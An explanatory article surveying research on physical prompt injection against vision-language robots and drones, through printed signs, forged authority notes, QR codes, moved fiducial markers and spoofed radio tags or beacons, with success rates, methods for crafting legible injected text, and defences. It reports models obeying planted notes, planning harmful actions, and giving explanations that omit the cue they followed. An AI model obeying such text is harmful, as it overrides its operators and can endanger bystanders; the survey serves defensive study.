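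The researchers also tried a computed patch of meaningless colours, like the ones that mislead robot arms. On the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture misled LLaVA-v1.6, an open model, 10% of the time, and one covering 64% misled it 40% of the time. LLaVA isn't one of the two models in the main tests, so the comparison with those results is rough, but a patch covering 64% of the picture would be hard to place and easy to notice.

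### How much the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments knew the task and the prompt, had sample pictures of the scene, and tested signs on the same model. The prompt was directly useful in the tracking task because it named the police department, and the search put that name on the wrong car. Three other studies tested attackers who knew less.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can't see the user's request, can't query the robot and knows only the system's name. Knowing the name helped in a small test. The researchers told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture, which also contained a written instruction to give a different answer. When the instruction mentioned no name, ChatGPT and Claude followed it, but Gemini and Doubao,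 a Chinese model, counted the lights. All four ignored the instruction when it addressed someone called Bob and followed it when it addressed Nova. An attacker could easily learn a delivery robot's name if it is painted on the side.

Since the attacker can't test phrases on the robot, the researchers chose the phrase that a different model could read most reliably. Another language model writes 100 candidates, and a program pastes each one into many pictures at random sizes and angles. For each picture, it then calculates

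reading difficulty = −Σ log(probability the reader model gives to each correct piece of text)

A piece of text to which the reader assigns a 90% probability adds 0.1 to the total, and one with a 10% probability adds 2.3. The researchers choose the phrase with the lowest average. In a real-world comparison of three phrases, the easiest to read had the highest success rate and the hardest never worked. The researchers also used CLIP to estimate which parts of a scene attract a model's attention, but position mattered less than the choice of phrase. Three positions for the same object gave success rates of 70%, 82% and 87%.

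In simulated city streets and homes, this attack succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials against GPT-4o. It succeeded in 16% to 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers attributed to that model's weaker reading ability. GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer in 20% of trials when answering questions about the city but in 92% when planning a task there, so a model's result on one task may not predict its result on another.

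*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines a more serious outcome, in which text on a wall leads a household robot to plan something harmful, such as breaking objects or hurting a person or animal. The robot had no instruction from a user. The attacker had no access to the robot's model or prompt and developed the wording on substitute models. One model wrote candidates, another acted as the robot and a third suggested improvements, for up to ten rounds.

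Across 3,957 harmful instructions, the attack worked 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5. The substitute robot was a Qwen model, which may partly explain why the attack worked best on Qwen3-VL-Plus. The basic instructions, before any refinement, succeeded 29% of the time when the researchers typed them to the model and 57% when the same words appeared in the scene. The models' safeguards against harmful requests seem to work less well on text in a picture.

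The same study tested text containing false prohibitions, meant to make the robot abandon ordinary chores. GPT-4o produced a successful plan for 53% of the chores without the text and 13% with it. Qwen3-VL fell from 60% to 14%. Claude 3.5 fell only from 22% to 14%, but it succeeded at few chores even without the text.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, gave their attacker access to the place itself, with permission to photograph it and put an object such as a whiteboard there. The text stayed the same, and the program searched for the best position and angle, scoring each one as

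J = Y − λV

Y is 1 if the text misleads the model and 0 if it doesn't. V ranges from 0, for an object that looks entirely natural in its location, to 1, for one that looks absurd. The researchers set λ to 0.3, so a successful placement always scores at least 0.7 and a failed one never scores above 0. A natural look therefore affects the program's choice only between placements that work.

The robot only had to describe what it saw, and the text was meant to make it describe, for example, an office as a library. The attack worked in 58% to 67% of frames in three virtual places, with the camera moving along different routes. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rates, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash was only slightly less vulnerable, at 58% to 62%.

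Li and Chen also compared styles of wording. Text that openly told the model to drop its instructions succeeded 66.9% of the time. A library welcome notice containing no order succeeded 44.6% of the time and looked more natural. Such a notice could be a real library sign that someone has moved.

### What the researchers tested with real objects

Most of these numbers come from pictures with text added by computer. The table shows where a real camera photographed a real sign.

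| Study | Real objects | Images and simulation | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Printed signs in photographs from a small robotic car | Landing, driving and tracking images, and a simulated drone flight | The model chose the attacker's action or answer |
| Ling and colleagues | Text on a bag, book, screen and poster, in front of a camera-equipped ground vehicle | Two simulators, ten models | The answer contained the attacker's target word |
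| Li, Kang and colleagues | None | Text pasted onto pictures of simulated homes, six models | GPT-4o judged that the attack had produced harmful behaviour |
| Li and Chen | Text on objects in a real office, home and neighbourhood | Three virtual places | The model described the place wrongly |

Ling and colleagues ran the widest set of physical tests. They tested a vehicle in an office, in another building and on an outdoor road. The vehicle sent pictures to a server, where a model chose its next move. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials with GPT-4o, 98% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% with Llama 3.2 90B. Darkness made little difference, and GPT-4o's rate was still 95% at nine in the evening.

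Distance and angle made a large difference. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% at one metre to 70% at four metres and 36% at five, though distance may only delay the attack, because a robot driving towards a sign will eventually see it up close. When the camera saw the text from 60 degrees to the side, GPT-4o's rate was 12%, and none of the six models was above 31%. The attack was robust only at smaller angles, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes of viewpoint. On bumpy grass, where the pictures blurred, GPT-4o's rate was 30%.

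Their measure may also overcount successes. A model could use the target word just to report the text, without following it, and still be counted. The navigation prompt offered only six moves, including stopping, and the published rates have no baseline from the same scenes without the text. If the target word was one of those moves, the model might have chosen it in some of those scenes anyway.

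Li and Chen used a stricter measure that didn't count a model as fooled if it merely mentioned the text. Their real-world rates were lower, at 55.8% for GPT-4o mini and 52.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates come from 216 frames, many of them copies that the researchers had blurred, cropped, rotated or recoloured. If every photograph had all five kinds of altered copy, only 36 frames were originals. A person placed the objects, following a model's written directions.

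Text was also less effective in the real world in a study of smart glasses. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on pictures from more than 200 real places. The attacker could guess the kind of scene but not the wearer's question. The highest success rate was 96% in simulated tests and 60% in real ones. Some of the text used fluorescent ink that people hardly notice, so we can't rely on bystanders to spot the sign.

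Some researchers test these attacks without a camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) adds the attacker's text directly to the list of things the robot has observed, as if the robot had read it perfectly. This isolates the language model's reaction to the text, but the paper describes the resulting success rates as an upper limit because real cameras and text-recognition software make errors.

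None of the physical tests shows a full-sized robot or car carrying out an attacker's order among people. Burbano et al. and Ling et al. measured a model's decision, and Li and Chen measured a description. A separate collision guard could still have stopped the machine.

### Ignoring the text

One defence is to tell the model not to follow text in its surroundings. When Li and Chen tried this, the success rates of their attacks in the virtual places fell from 63.1% to 48.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65.1% to 43.4% with GPT-4o mini. Warning the model about objects that seemed to float or face an odd way lowered the rates to about 40%. They also asked Gemini to output a code word whenever a picture contained instructions, but it missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of the harmless pictures.

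A separate safety filter also gave only partial protection. When Li, Kang and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, to filter their attack on Qwen3-VL, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 52%.

Covering all text in the picture before the model sees it gave the strongest protection of the defences that Ling and colleagues compared, but it also hides the text on every genuine sign. Covering only text with suspicious keywords keeps most signs readable, but an attacker can avoid those keywords. Checking who wrote each sign would avoid this trade-off, although Burbano and colleagues doubt it can work on public streets, where no one can list everybody entitled to give directions.

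Models that follow forged signs don't reliably follow genuine ones either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* tested a model with no added protection on edited street scenes. The model turned right because of an advertisement, but it drove forward as instructed when a "Road Closed" sign stood in the way.

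## Why do models obey a sign they have read?

A vision-language model receives its user's order and the words on a nearby sign as parts of one input, and nothing in its design forces it to treat them differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, where programmers can ensure that a stranger's text is handled only as data and never run as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

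Even so, models ignore many signs. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (August 2026) tested which ones they obey. They photographed plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets on a table beneath a robot arm. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. Each photograph also showed a printed note in the same place below the baskets.

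The researchers wrote 20 notes, five in each of four categories:

- ordinary labels, such as one calling a basket the default for fruit
- new sorting rules
- messages that appeared to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority
- direct contradictions of the user's order

A harmless note reading "Have a nice day!" served as the baseline. The user told the robot to put a fruit in the blue basket, told it to put a banana there, or stated the whole sorting rule and asked it to begin with a fruit. With three table layouts, three models and ten repeats of each combination, there were 5,670 trials. In each trial, the model returned an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short explanation, but the arm didn't carry out the plan.

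### Which notes worked

The table shows how often each model chose what the attacker wanted, averaged over the three orders.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the order | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
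| Harmless note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are less precise than the number of trials suggests. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the ten repeats were often near copies. Each model was tested on only 180 different combinations of note, order and layout.

Ordinary labels failed in all 1,350 trials, but a label on a dangerous roof fooled the drone that Burbano and colleagues tested. This is probably because the drone had to judge which roof was safe and the label supplied an answer, whereas the order in the fruit-sorting test already specified the basket or the rule. A false label is probably most dangerous when the user's order leaves the robot something to work out. For example, a delivery robot told to use "the staff entrance" has to rely on the label to find the right door.

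More detailed orders did not protect the models. Forged signs with new sorting rules never worked when the order only said to put a fruit or a banana in the blue basket. When the order stated the sorting rule, the signs worked 38% of the time on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that stating a rule gives an attacker a rule to replace with a forged sign.

That explanation fits, but the order with the rule also differed in other ways. It mentioned all three baskets, and the model had to work out the right one instead of being told directly. The explanation also doesn't account for the rise in GPT-4o's overall rate from 19.2% to 30.0% when the order specified a banana instead of any fruit, since neither order contained a rule.

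Averages also understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one note that works. The note that posed as an operator's override worked in 80% of trials on average across the three models. It must have worked at least about 40% of the time on Qwen, eight times that model's overall rate, even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini. Some other notes worked on only one model. One that asked for a carrot instead of a fruit fooled Gemini every time under the two simpler orders but never fooled GPT-4o or Qwen. The researchers wrote all 20 notes by hand, and an automatic search like the one Burbano and colleagues used might find more effective ones.

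### Mentioning a note and complying with it

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for references to the note. Of the successful attacks, 99.9% came with an explanation that mentioned it. This lets them split the success rate into two parts:

attack success rate ≈ P(mention) × P(comply | mention)

P(mention) is the share of trials in which the explanation mentions the note, and P(comply | mention) is the attack's success rate in those trials.

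| Model | Mentions the note | Complies once it mentions it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.351 | 0.767 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.521 | 0.564 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.050 |

The attacks had similar success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the notes more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to comply with the notes it mentioned.

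Qwen mentioned notes less often than GPT-4o and complied with them at a lower rate, and the difference in compliance affects attack success more. Attacks on Qwen would have succeeded 7.3% of the time (0.351 × 0.207) if it had mentioned notes as often as GPT-4o, and 18.6% of the time (0.242 × 0.767) if it had instead complied at GPT-4o's rate.

The researchers interpret the first factor as attention to text in the scene and the second as deference to it. If that is right, sharper or weaker eyesight would change only the first, and a designer should work mainly on the second. But the close match between the products and the measured success rates is no evidence for that reading. The full formula has a second term, for attacks that succeed without a mention:

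attack success rate = P(mention) × P(comply | mention) + P(no mention) × P(comply | no mention)

Almost every successful attack came with a mention, so the second term is close to zero and the first must be close to the success rate.

### What an explanation can't prove

The reply format makes it hard to use mentions of the note as a measure of attention. The models had to give the item and basket first and the explanation last, so they had already written their choice when they began to explain it. If a model had put fruit in the red basket, the note was the obvious way to explain that unusual choice. A model that followed the order had no need to mention the note, even if it had read every word. GPT-4o's low rate of mentions may therefore be partly a result of its resistance to notes rather than a cause of it.

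The researchers also counted mentions by searching for keywords, such as "sign", "override" and "despite", and for phrases from each note. A match shows that the words appear in the explanation, but not whether or how the note affected the choice.

Other experiments show that a model can mention a misleading cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colours of shapes, adding marks to the picture that pointed to a wrong answer. On 50 questions that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the wrong answer 88% of the time. Adding a written hint for the same wrong answer raised this to 98%, but the share of questions on which the model followed a cue without mentioning any fell from 80% to 12%.

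Text may be easier to mention than other cues. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, the explanation mentioned only the written hint. Models can also follow cues without mentioning them. A model recorded under the name gpt-6-luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions comparing pictures, and its explanations never mentioned them. The 99.9% figure from the fruit-sorting test therefore can't be a general rule.

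Asking for the explanation first might not help much. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, errors rose in seven of 12 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the 18 models they studied tended to settle on an answer early and then reinforce it. Long, fluent reasoning could look as if it came from the picture when the model was following text.

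The evidence that the notes caused the wrong choices comes from changing the picture and observing the result, so it doesn't depend on the models' accounts of themselves. The harmless note never produced a wrong choice, and neither did any of the 20 others once the researchers covered their text.

### Why a claim of authority works

Chat systems mark each piece of text to show whether it came from the designers, the user or an outside source. Models are supposed to obey the designers and the user, and to treat outside text as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, whatever its marker. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about the source and 70% when it showed the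 most. These attacks used typed text, but a sign written in an operator's style may work for the same reason.

Models are also poor at following the official order of priority among instructions. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, for example about the length of an answer, and put the higher-priority one in the designers' part of the prompt. GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction only 40.8% of the time on average, although it followed single instructions at least 85% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini followed it 45.8% of the time, so a larger model is not necessarily better at this.

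Social cues in ordinary words can influence a model more than an instruction's place in the prompt. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured how much each of two conflicting instructions influenced the first word of Llama-3.1-8B's answer. The instruction with priority had at least as much influence as the other in 6.5% of cases when its priority came from its place in the prompt, and in 71.0% when the prompt described it as what most professionals do. This result comes from one small model and covers only the first word of its answer.

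The evidence that authority in particular makes models comply is weaker. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested four levels of claimed authority on text-based agents. One model, gpt-oss-20b, complied more as the level rose, but Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air complied most at a level below the top. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), authoritative wording succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and neutral wording in 5 of 20. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054), and a helpful tone worked about as well as an authoritative one.

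The fruit-sorting test can't show whether models obey a note because of the authority it claims, because its notes differed in other ways too. Two of the five authority notes also gave the robot a reason to avoid the blue basket, such as a fault. GPT-4o's explanation for obeying one of them was that the basket was disabled, so the robot could not do as the user asked. That explanation relied on a false claim about the basket rather than on the note's authority. A plain note forbidding the blue basket, with no claimed author, worked 67% of the time on average.

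A fairer comparison keeps the attacker's goal the same and changes only the wording. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) does this with GPT-4o mini controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot's job was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. The paper's success rate is the average share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed, not the share of runs in which it completed them all.

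When the robot received the text as an observation, a bare order scored 20%, a claimed override from a supervisor 50%, and a notice giving a safety reason 70%, each over only five runs. The override took effect almost at once, and the robot put no food in the fridge. But the robot stopped working before it had found the second object, which lowered the override's score. A believable reason may therefore be at least as effective as a claim of authority.

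A longer task was harder for the attacker. The average score across three kinds of wording was 63% for breaking the two objects but 15% for putting a knife in a microwave, which took four steps in the right order.

### How one robot's sign can affect another

Nagaraja and colleagues then gave the same fridge task to teams of two or three robots. A single request to the model contained everything the robots could see, and the reply gave each robot's next action. The attacker's false safety notice appeared in one robot's observations.

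Bob carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs when only Alice could see the text, but Alice never did when only Bob could see it. In a team of three, text shown to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in 60% of runs each, while text shown to Charlie affected neither of the others.

The researchers attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches Bob's observations. That can't be right for a single request, because a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything. Their counts fit a different explanation, that the model tends to give the extra job to robots later in the list. When both robots had the text in view, Bob performed an average of 7.2 of the attacker's actions per run and Alice 2.4.

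This pattern makes an attack harder to trace, because the robot that breaks the egg may never have been near the sign, and the one that read the sign may look normal. In 13 of the 30 runs with attacks on teams, the robots achieved at least part of the attacker's goal and also finished their real task, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

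Giving each robot its own request mostly stopped the attack from spreading. When only Alice was shown the text, Bob carried out the attacker's actions in 60% of runs with a shared request and in none with separate requests. The same shared-request test had earlier given 100%, so rates based on five runs are rough. Even with separate requests, Alice still followed the text, and Bob followed it every time when both robots could see it.

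The robots also shared a memory, which gave the attack another route. The researchers tried 12 new versions of the text against the separate requests. Eleven failed to make Bob do anything destructive, apparently because his own prompt still stated the real task. The twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food he was carrying. In five runs, this version entered Bob's memory every time and his reasoning four times, but he broke the egg only once, after finishing his real task. Ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete would remove that opportunity, though keeping separate memories would be more thorough. The researchers didn't test either change.

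No robot in these tests had to read the text through a camera, so all these figures may be higher than they would be for real signs. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 35.6% of the time as typed text but at most 7.7% of the time when the same text appeared in an image. For Qwen3-VL, the rates were almost equal, at 48.9% and 48.2%. The results for teams may therefore be far too high for a robot that reads text in images poorly and about right for one that reads it well. A more skilled attacker might also succeed more often than these figures suggest, because the researchers didn't search systematically for the most effective wording.

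### Three simple defences

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on all 20 notes. The first added a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene. The second sent the picture, the order and the model's plan back to the same model in a separate request, and the model corrected the plan if it didn't match the order. The third used text-recognition software to find any writing in the picture and cover it with a plain colour.

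| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction worked much better here than a similar one did for Li and Chen, whose attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time. But when the order stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time, one reporting a fault with the blue basket and one forbidding its use. Those two notes account for about half of the attacks on GPT-4o that succeeded despite the instruction.

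The second check can fail because the checker's input includes the same note. On Gemini, most of the attacks that survived this check used notes about a fault or a safety rule. Giving the checker only the order and the plan, without the picture, would hide the note but also remove the information needed to judge whether the plan suits the scene.

Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. But each note was clearly printed and lay in a known place, and text-recognition software might miss faint or slanted handwriting. The larger problem is that many robots have to read. With all text covered, a warehouse robot can't identify a shelf, a kitchen robot can't read a packet, and a hospital robot can't tell medicines apart by their labels. The defences left ordinary performance unchanged in the fruit-sorting tasks, but none of those tasks required reading, so the result is weak evidence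 about jobs like these.

The test also contained no genuine warnings. If the blue basket really had been unsafe, avoiding it would have been the right response to the safety note, but the researchers counted avoiding it as a successful attack. Models already ignore some helpful signs without such a defence, and these results can't show how many more they would ignore with one.

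## How can QR codes, tags and radio messages be forged?

Anyone can print a valid QR code, copy a simple radio tag or transmit a Bluetooth beacon's identity number, because these signs normally include no proof of who issued them. The standards for radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment require a digital signature, which keeps outsiders from forging messages but doesn't stop an approved sender from sending false information.

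Codes and radio messages also get past some defences against forged writing. In the fruit-sorting test, covering all the text in a picture stopped every attack that used a printed note, but a QR code has no visible words to cover.

### What a QR code contains

A QR code is a grid of dark and light squares, with 21 to 177 squares on each side. It contains fixed patterns that help the decoder find it, the type and length of the data, the message, and extra bytes for repairing damage. The largest code can hold 2,953 bytes, or about a page of English. A person can't tell by looking whether a code holds a door number or a page of instructions.

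QR codes have four levels of error correction, which can restore roughly 7%, 15%, 25% and 30% of a code's bytes. GS1 UK's *Error correction levels* suggests the lowest level for a code on a screen and the next one up for a code on a product in a shop.

The extra bytes come from a public formula called a Reed–Solomon code. At the lowest level of error correction, the smallest QR code has 26 bytes, of which 19 hold data and 7 are extra. Only some combinations of 26 bytes are valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least 8 places. If a scratch spoils two bytes, the damaged code is much closer to the original than to any other valid combination, so the decoder restores the original. The QR standard allows at most two bytes to be repaired in this code, to reduce the risk of restoring the wrong message.

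Changing a genuine code's message with a few pen marks is hard, because an attacker would have to alter at least six of the 26 bytes before the decoder "repaired" the code into a different message. But the attacker can stick a new code on top. Free software can calculate the correct error-correction bytes for any message, because the formula contains no secret. A robot that successfully decodes a code has therefore recovered the printed message but has no evidence of who printed it.

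Error correction doesn't protect the three large squares in the corners of a QR code. Covering one of them usually makes the code unreadable, even if all the data is intact. A piece of tape can therefore keep out a robot that needs a code to enter a building, or let in a robot that enters unless a code forbids it.

### A replaced code that decodes to false data

Suppose the delivery robot scans a code at each door. If the data in the code specifies whether robots may enter, an attacker can print a code that permits entry. The decoder and other software then work as designed, but with false data.

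A safer code would contain only a door number, which the robot would look up in the university's records. The attacker could no longer invent a permission, and the robot could reject any number not in the records. But the attacker could still copy the code from a door where robots are allowed and stick it on one where they are not. To detect this, the robot would have to check that it was at the right door, perhaps using its satellite position or its map.

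A code can also contain a web address from which the robot downloads the rules. This is the riskiest of these designs if the robot opens any address, because the attacker can run the website and change the rules after putting up the sticker. The robot could prevent this by accepting only addresses on the university's own site. Criminals already trick people with replacement stickers, for example on parking meters.

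### A code that a language model takes as an order

A QR code can carry an environmental prompt injection if the robot passes the decoded text to a language model. The success rates in *When Prompts Control Robots* were an upper limit for written signs, because a camera can misread a sign. There is much less reason to expect lower rates with QR codes, since a decoder usually outputs either the exact text or nothing. The simulated kitchen robot is therefore a closer model of a robot that reads codes than of one that reads handwriting, although the researchers didn't test any codes.

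At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated a QR code attack on a real robot. The robot was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged machine about the size of a dog, running versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. The team used only the robot's standard camera and microphone. One code contained an instruction to find a person with shoes of a certain colour, run up and jump, according to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

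BT6 also spoke phrases near the robot and compared its actions before, during and after. The speech could make the robot act more aggressively. Neither attack required a stolen password or any change to the robot's software.

Antipov's demonstration shows that a printed code can redirect this robot with these models, but Antipov doesn't report how often this would happen, or at what distance and in what light. Antipov also doesn't explain whether a separate decoder read the code or the model read it directly from the picture. If a separate decoder does the reading, designers can defend the robot by discarding any code that contains more than a door number before its contents reach the model. If the model can read the pattern by itself, they would also have to mask the code in the picture.

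BT6 described three ways in which such an attack can go wrong for the robot's owner:

- The robot moves in a way that conflicts with its task or its safety rules.
- The attacker's text replaces the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of what it read earlier.

Shouting "stop" may not halt the robot, because the command may go through the same model that has accepted the attacker's order. A button that cuts power to the motors doesn't depend on the model. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards of this kind, as well as software that checks each action while the robot runs. They also point out that an instruction with no openly harmful words can lead to a dangerous movement, so a filter that looks for threatening language in decoded text would miss some attacks.

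One of the two models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, is already in commercial use. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes an inspection tool that uses the model on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. Inspecting equipment is a different task from choosing where to run, so the Black Hat demonstration is weak evidence about Spot's movements. If a forged code next to a gauge has any effect, it seems more likely to cause a false inspection report. Boston Dynamics also says improvements to the model reach the tool automatically. These updates could fix a weakness quickly, but they could also make a customer's security test out of date without any visible change to the robot.

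### A code that attacks the decoder

A decoder is a program, and it can have bugs. For example, a code might list its message length as 200 characters but contain only 20. If the decoder doesn't check for this mismatch and reject the code, it may read or write beyond the memory set aside for the message, which can crash the program or, in the worst case, let the attacker run software on the robot.

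In versions up to 4.7.0 of OpenCV, a free vision library that many robots use, a malformed QR code could crash an optional QR reader that came from the messaging app WeChat. The developers fixed the bug in 2023. If a robot runs its QR reader and its navigation in one program, such a crash could stop the robot, for example in a doorway.

The remedies are the same as for any software that opens untrusted files: installing updates promptly and running the decoder separately, with no access to the motors. Better training for the language model wouldn't help, because the damage happens before the model receives anything. A digital signature inside the code wouldn't help either, because the robot has to decode the code before it can check the signature.

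### Moved and copied markers

Robots use fiducial markers to work out their position rather than to read a message. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, steer by codes on the floor, and some drones use a printed marker to find their landing pad. The software relies on each marker having a known size and location, so an attacker can mislead the robot by moving a marker or replacing it with a copy of a different size.

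The size determines the distance:

distance = focal length × assumed width of marker ÷ width in the picture

Suppose a drone's camera has a focal length of 800 pixels and the marker on its landing pad is 20 cm wide. The drone calculates its height by multiplying the focal length by the marker's real width and dividing by the marker's width in the image. From 4 metres up, the marker appears 40 pixels wide, and the drone gets the right height. If someone replaces the marker with a copy half as wide, it appears 20 pixels wide from the same height, and the drone calculates 8 metres. The drone will overestimate its height by a factor of two all the way down and may still be descending fast when it reaches the ground. A separate height sensor, such as a downward-pointing laser, would reveal the error.

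Moving a marker shifts the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot measures where it is relative to the marker and adds that to the marker's position on the map. If someone moves the marker 2 metres east, the robot calculates a position 2 metres west of its true one and drives 2 metres too far east to compensate.

Turning a marker can also do harm, and the error grows with distance:

position error = 2 × distance × sin(angle ÷ 2)

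If a robot is 5 metres from a marker, turning the marker by 10 degrees shifts the robot's estimate of its own position by 87 cm. That could be enough to confuse the aisle with the shelves, although few people would notice a marker at that angle.

Most robots also track their movement by counting wheel turns, and combine the two estimates according to how precise each one is. In a simple version, the weight on the marker is

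weight = W² ÷ (W² + M²)

where W is the typical error of the wheel estimate and M is the typical error of the marker reading. If W is 10 cm and M is 2 cm, the marker gets 96% of the weight. A marker that someone has moved by 2 metres would then shift the robot's estimate by 1.92 metres. The marker does so much damage because it is normally so accurate.

As a defence, a robot can ignore a marker if the position it indicates differs too much from the position estimated from the wheels. A common limit is three times the difference that the software expects, or 31 cm in this example. The robot would reject a marker moved by 2 metres but accept one moved by 25 cm. An attacker could therefore move a row of markers, the first by 25 cm, the next by 50 cm, and so on. Each reading would differ only slightly from the robot's latest estimate, and after ten markers the robot would be about 2.5 metres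 off course.

The limit also has to widen when the robot is less sure of its position. After a long stretch without markers, W might grow to 70 cm, which would raise the limit to 2.1 metres, and the robot would accept the marker that had moved by 2 metres. But if the limit is too narrow, the robot may reject a genuine marker that would have corrected its position, for example after its wheels slip by 40 cm on a wet floor.

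Copying a marker is easy, even for someone who has never seen the original. One common AprilTag family has 587 patterns, all of them public. The patterns are designed to differ enough that dirt or blur rarely turns one into another, but nothing in a pattern shows who printed it. A language filter can't catch a forged marker because markers contain no words.

### Radio tags and Bluetooth beacons

A radio tag, such as the label on a warehouse pallet or a staff access card, sends an identity number to a nearby reader. The simplest tags send the same number to every reader, so an attacker can read the number and write it to a blank tag. The robot's reader then can't distinguish the copy from the original. A copied tag could make a robot collect the wrong pallet or enter a closed area.

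More secure tags contain a secret key. The reader sends a new random number each time, and the tag returns an answer calculated from that number and the key. Recording old answers doesn't help an attacker, because the next random number will be different. The main standard for long-range warehouse tags has included commands for this exchange since 2013, but they are optional. The exchange protects a robot only if the buyer chose tags and readers that support it and the robot's software refuses tags that don't.

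Bluetooth beacons are usually easier to imitate. A beacon in Apple's iBeacon format repeatedly broadcasts an identity number and a figure for how strong its signal is one metre away. Any phone nearby can receive both, and ordinary Bluetooth equipment can send them again. A robot can estimate its distance from the beacon with

distance in metres = 10^((P − R) ÷ 10n)

where P is the stated strength at one metre, R is the strength the robot receives, and n describes how quickly the signal fades, with a value of about 2 in open space. If P is −59 and R is −79, the result is 10 metres. If the attacker's beacon states −79 for P instead, the robot calculates 1 metre from the same signal. A robot that applies a door's rules when it comes within 2 metres would start to apply them much too early. Even an honest beacon gives only a rough distance, because walls and people weaken its signal.

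Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. GPS signals contain no data that lets a receiver directly check their source, according to Pham and Xiong's *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation data since July 2025, but the signatures protect only receivers that check them. They also don't fully prevent an attacker from recording genuine signals and resending them later.

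### Who signs the messages that vehicles receive?

Pham and Xiong describe how roadside equipment can also send traffic signs to vehicles by radio, so the vehicles don't need image recognition to read them, and can warn them of dangers across a large area. Other messages give the colour of a traffic light, the time until it changes and a map of the lanes it controls. Cars with the right radio also broadcast their own position, speed and direction, usually up to ten times a second.

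The United States standard for protecting these messages is IEEE 1609.2. Europe uses ETSI TS 103 097, which builds on it. The sender signs each message with a secret key and supplies a certificate, a short file in which a recognised authority confirms the sender's public key. The certificate also lists the types of message the sender may issue and can limit where and when those messages are valid.

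A receiver checks that the signature matches the message, that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and is still valid, that the certificate allows this type of message, and that the message is recent. A private car's certificate doesn't cover traffic-light messages, so its owner can't use the car's key to announce a green light. As long as the keys stay secret and nobody breaks the signature scheme, a stranger with a transmitter can't produce a message that passes these checks.

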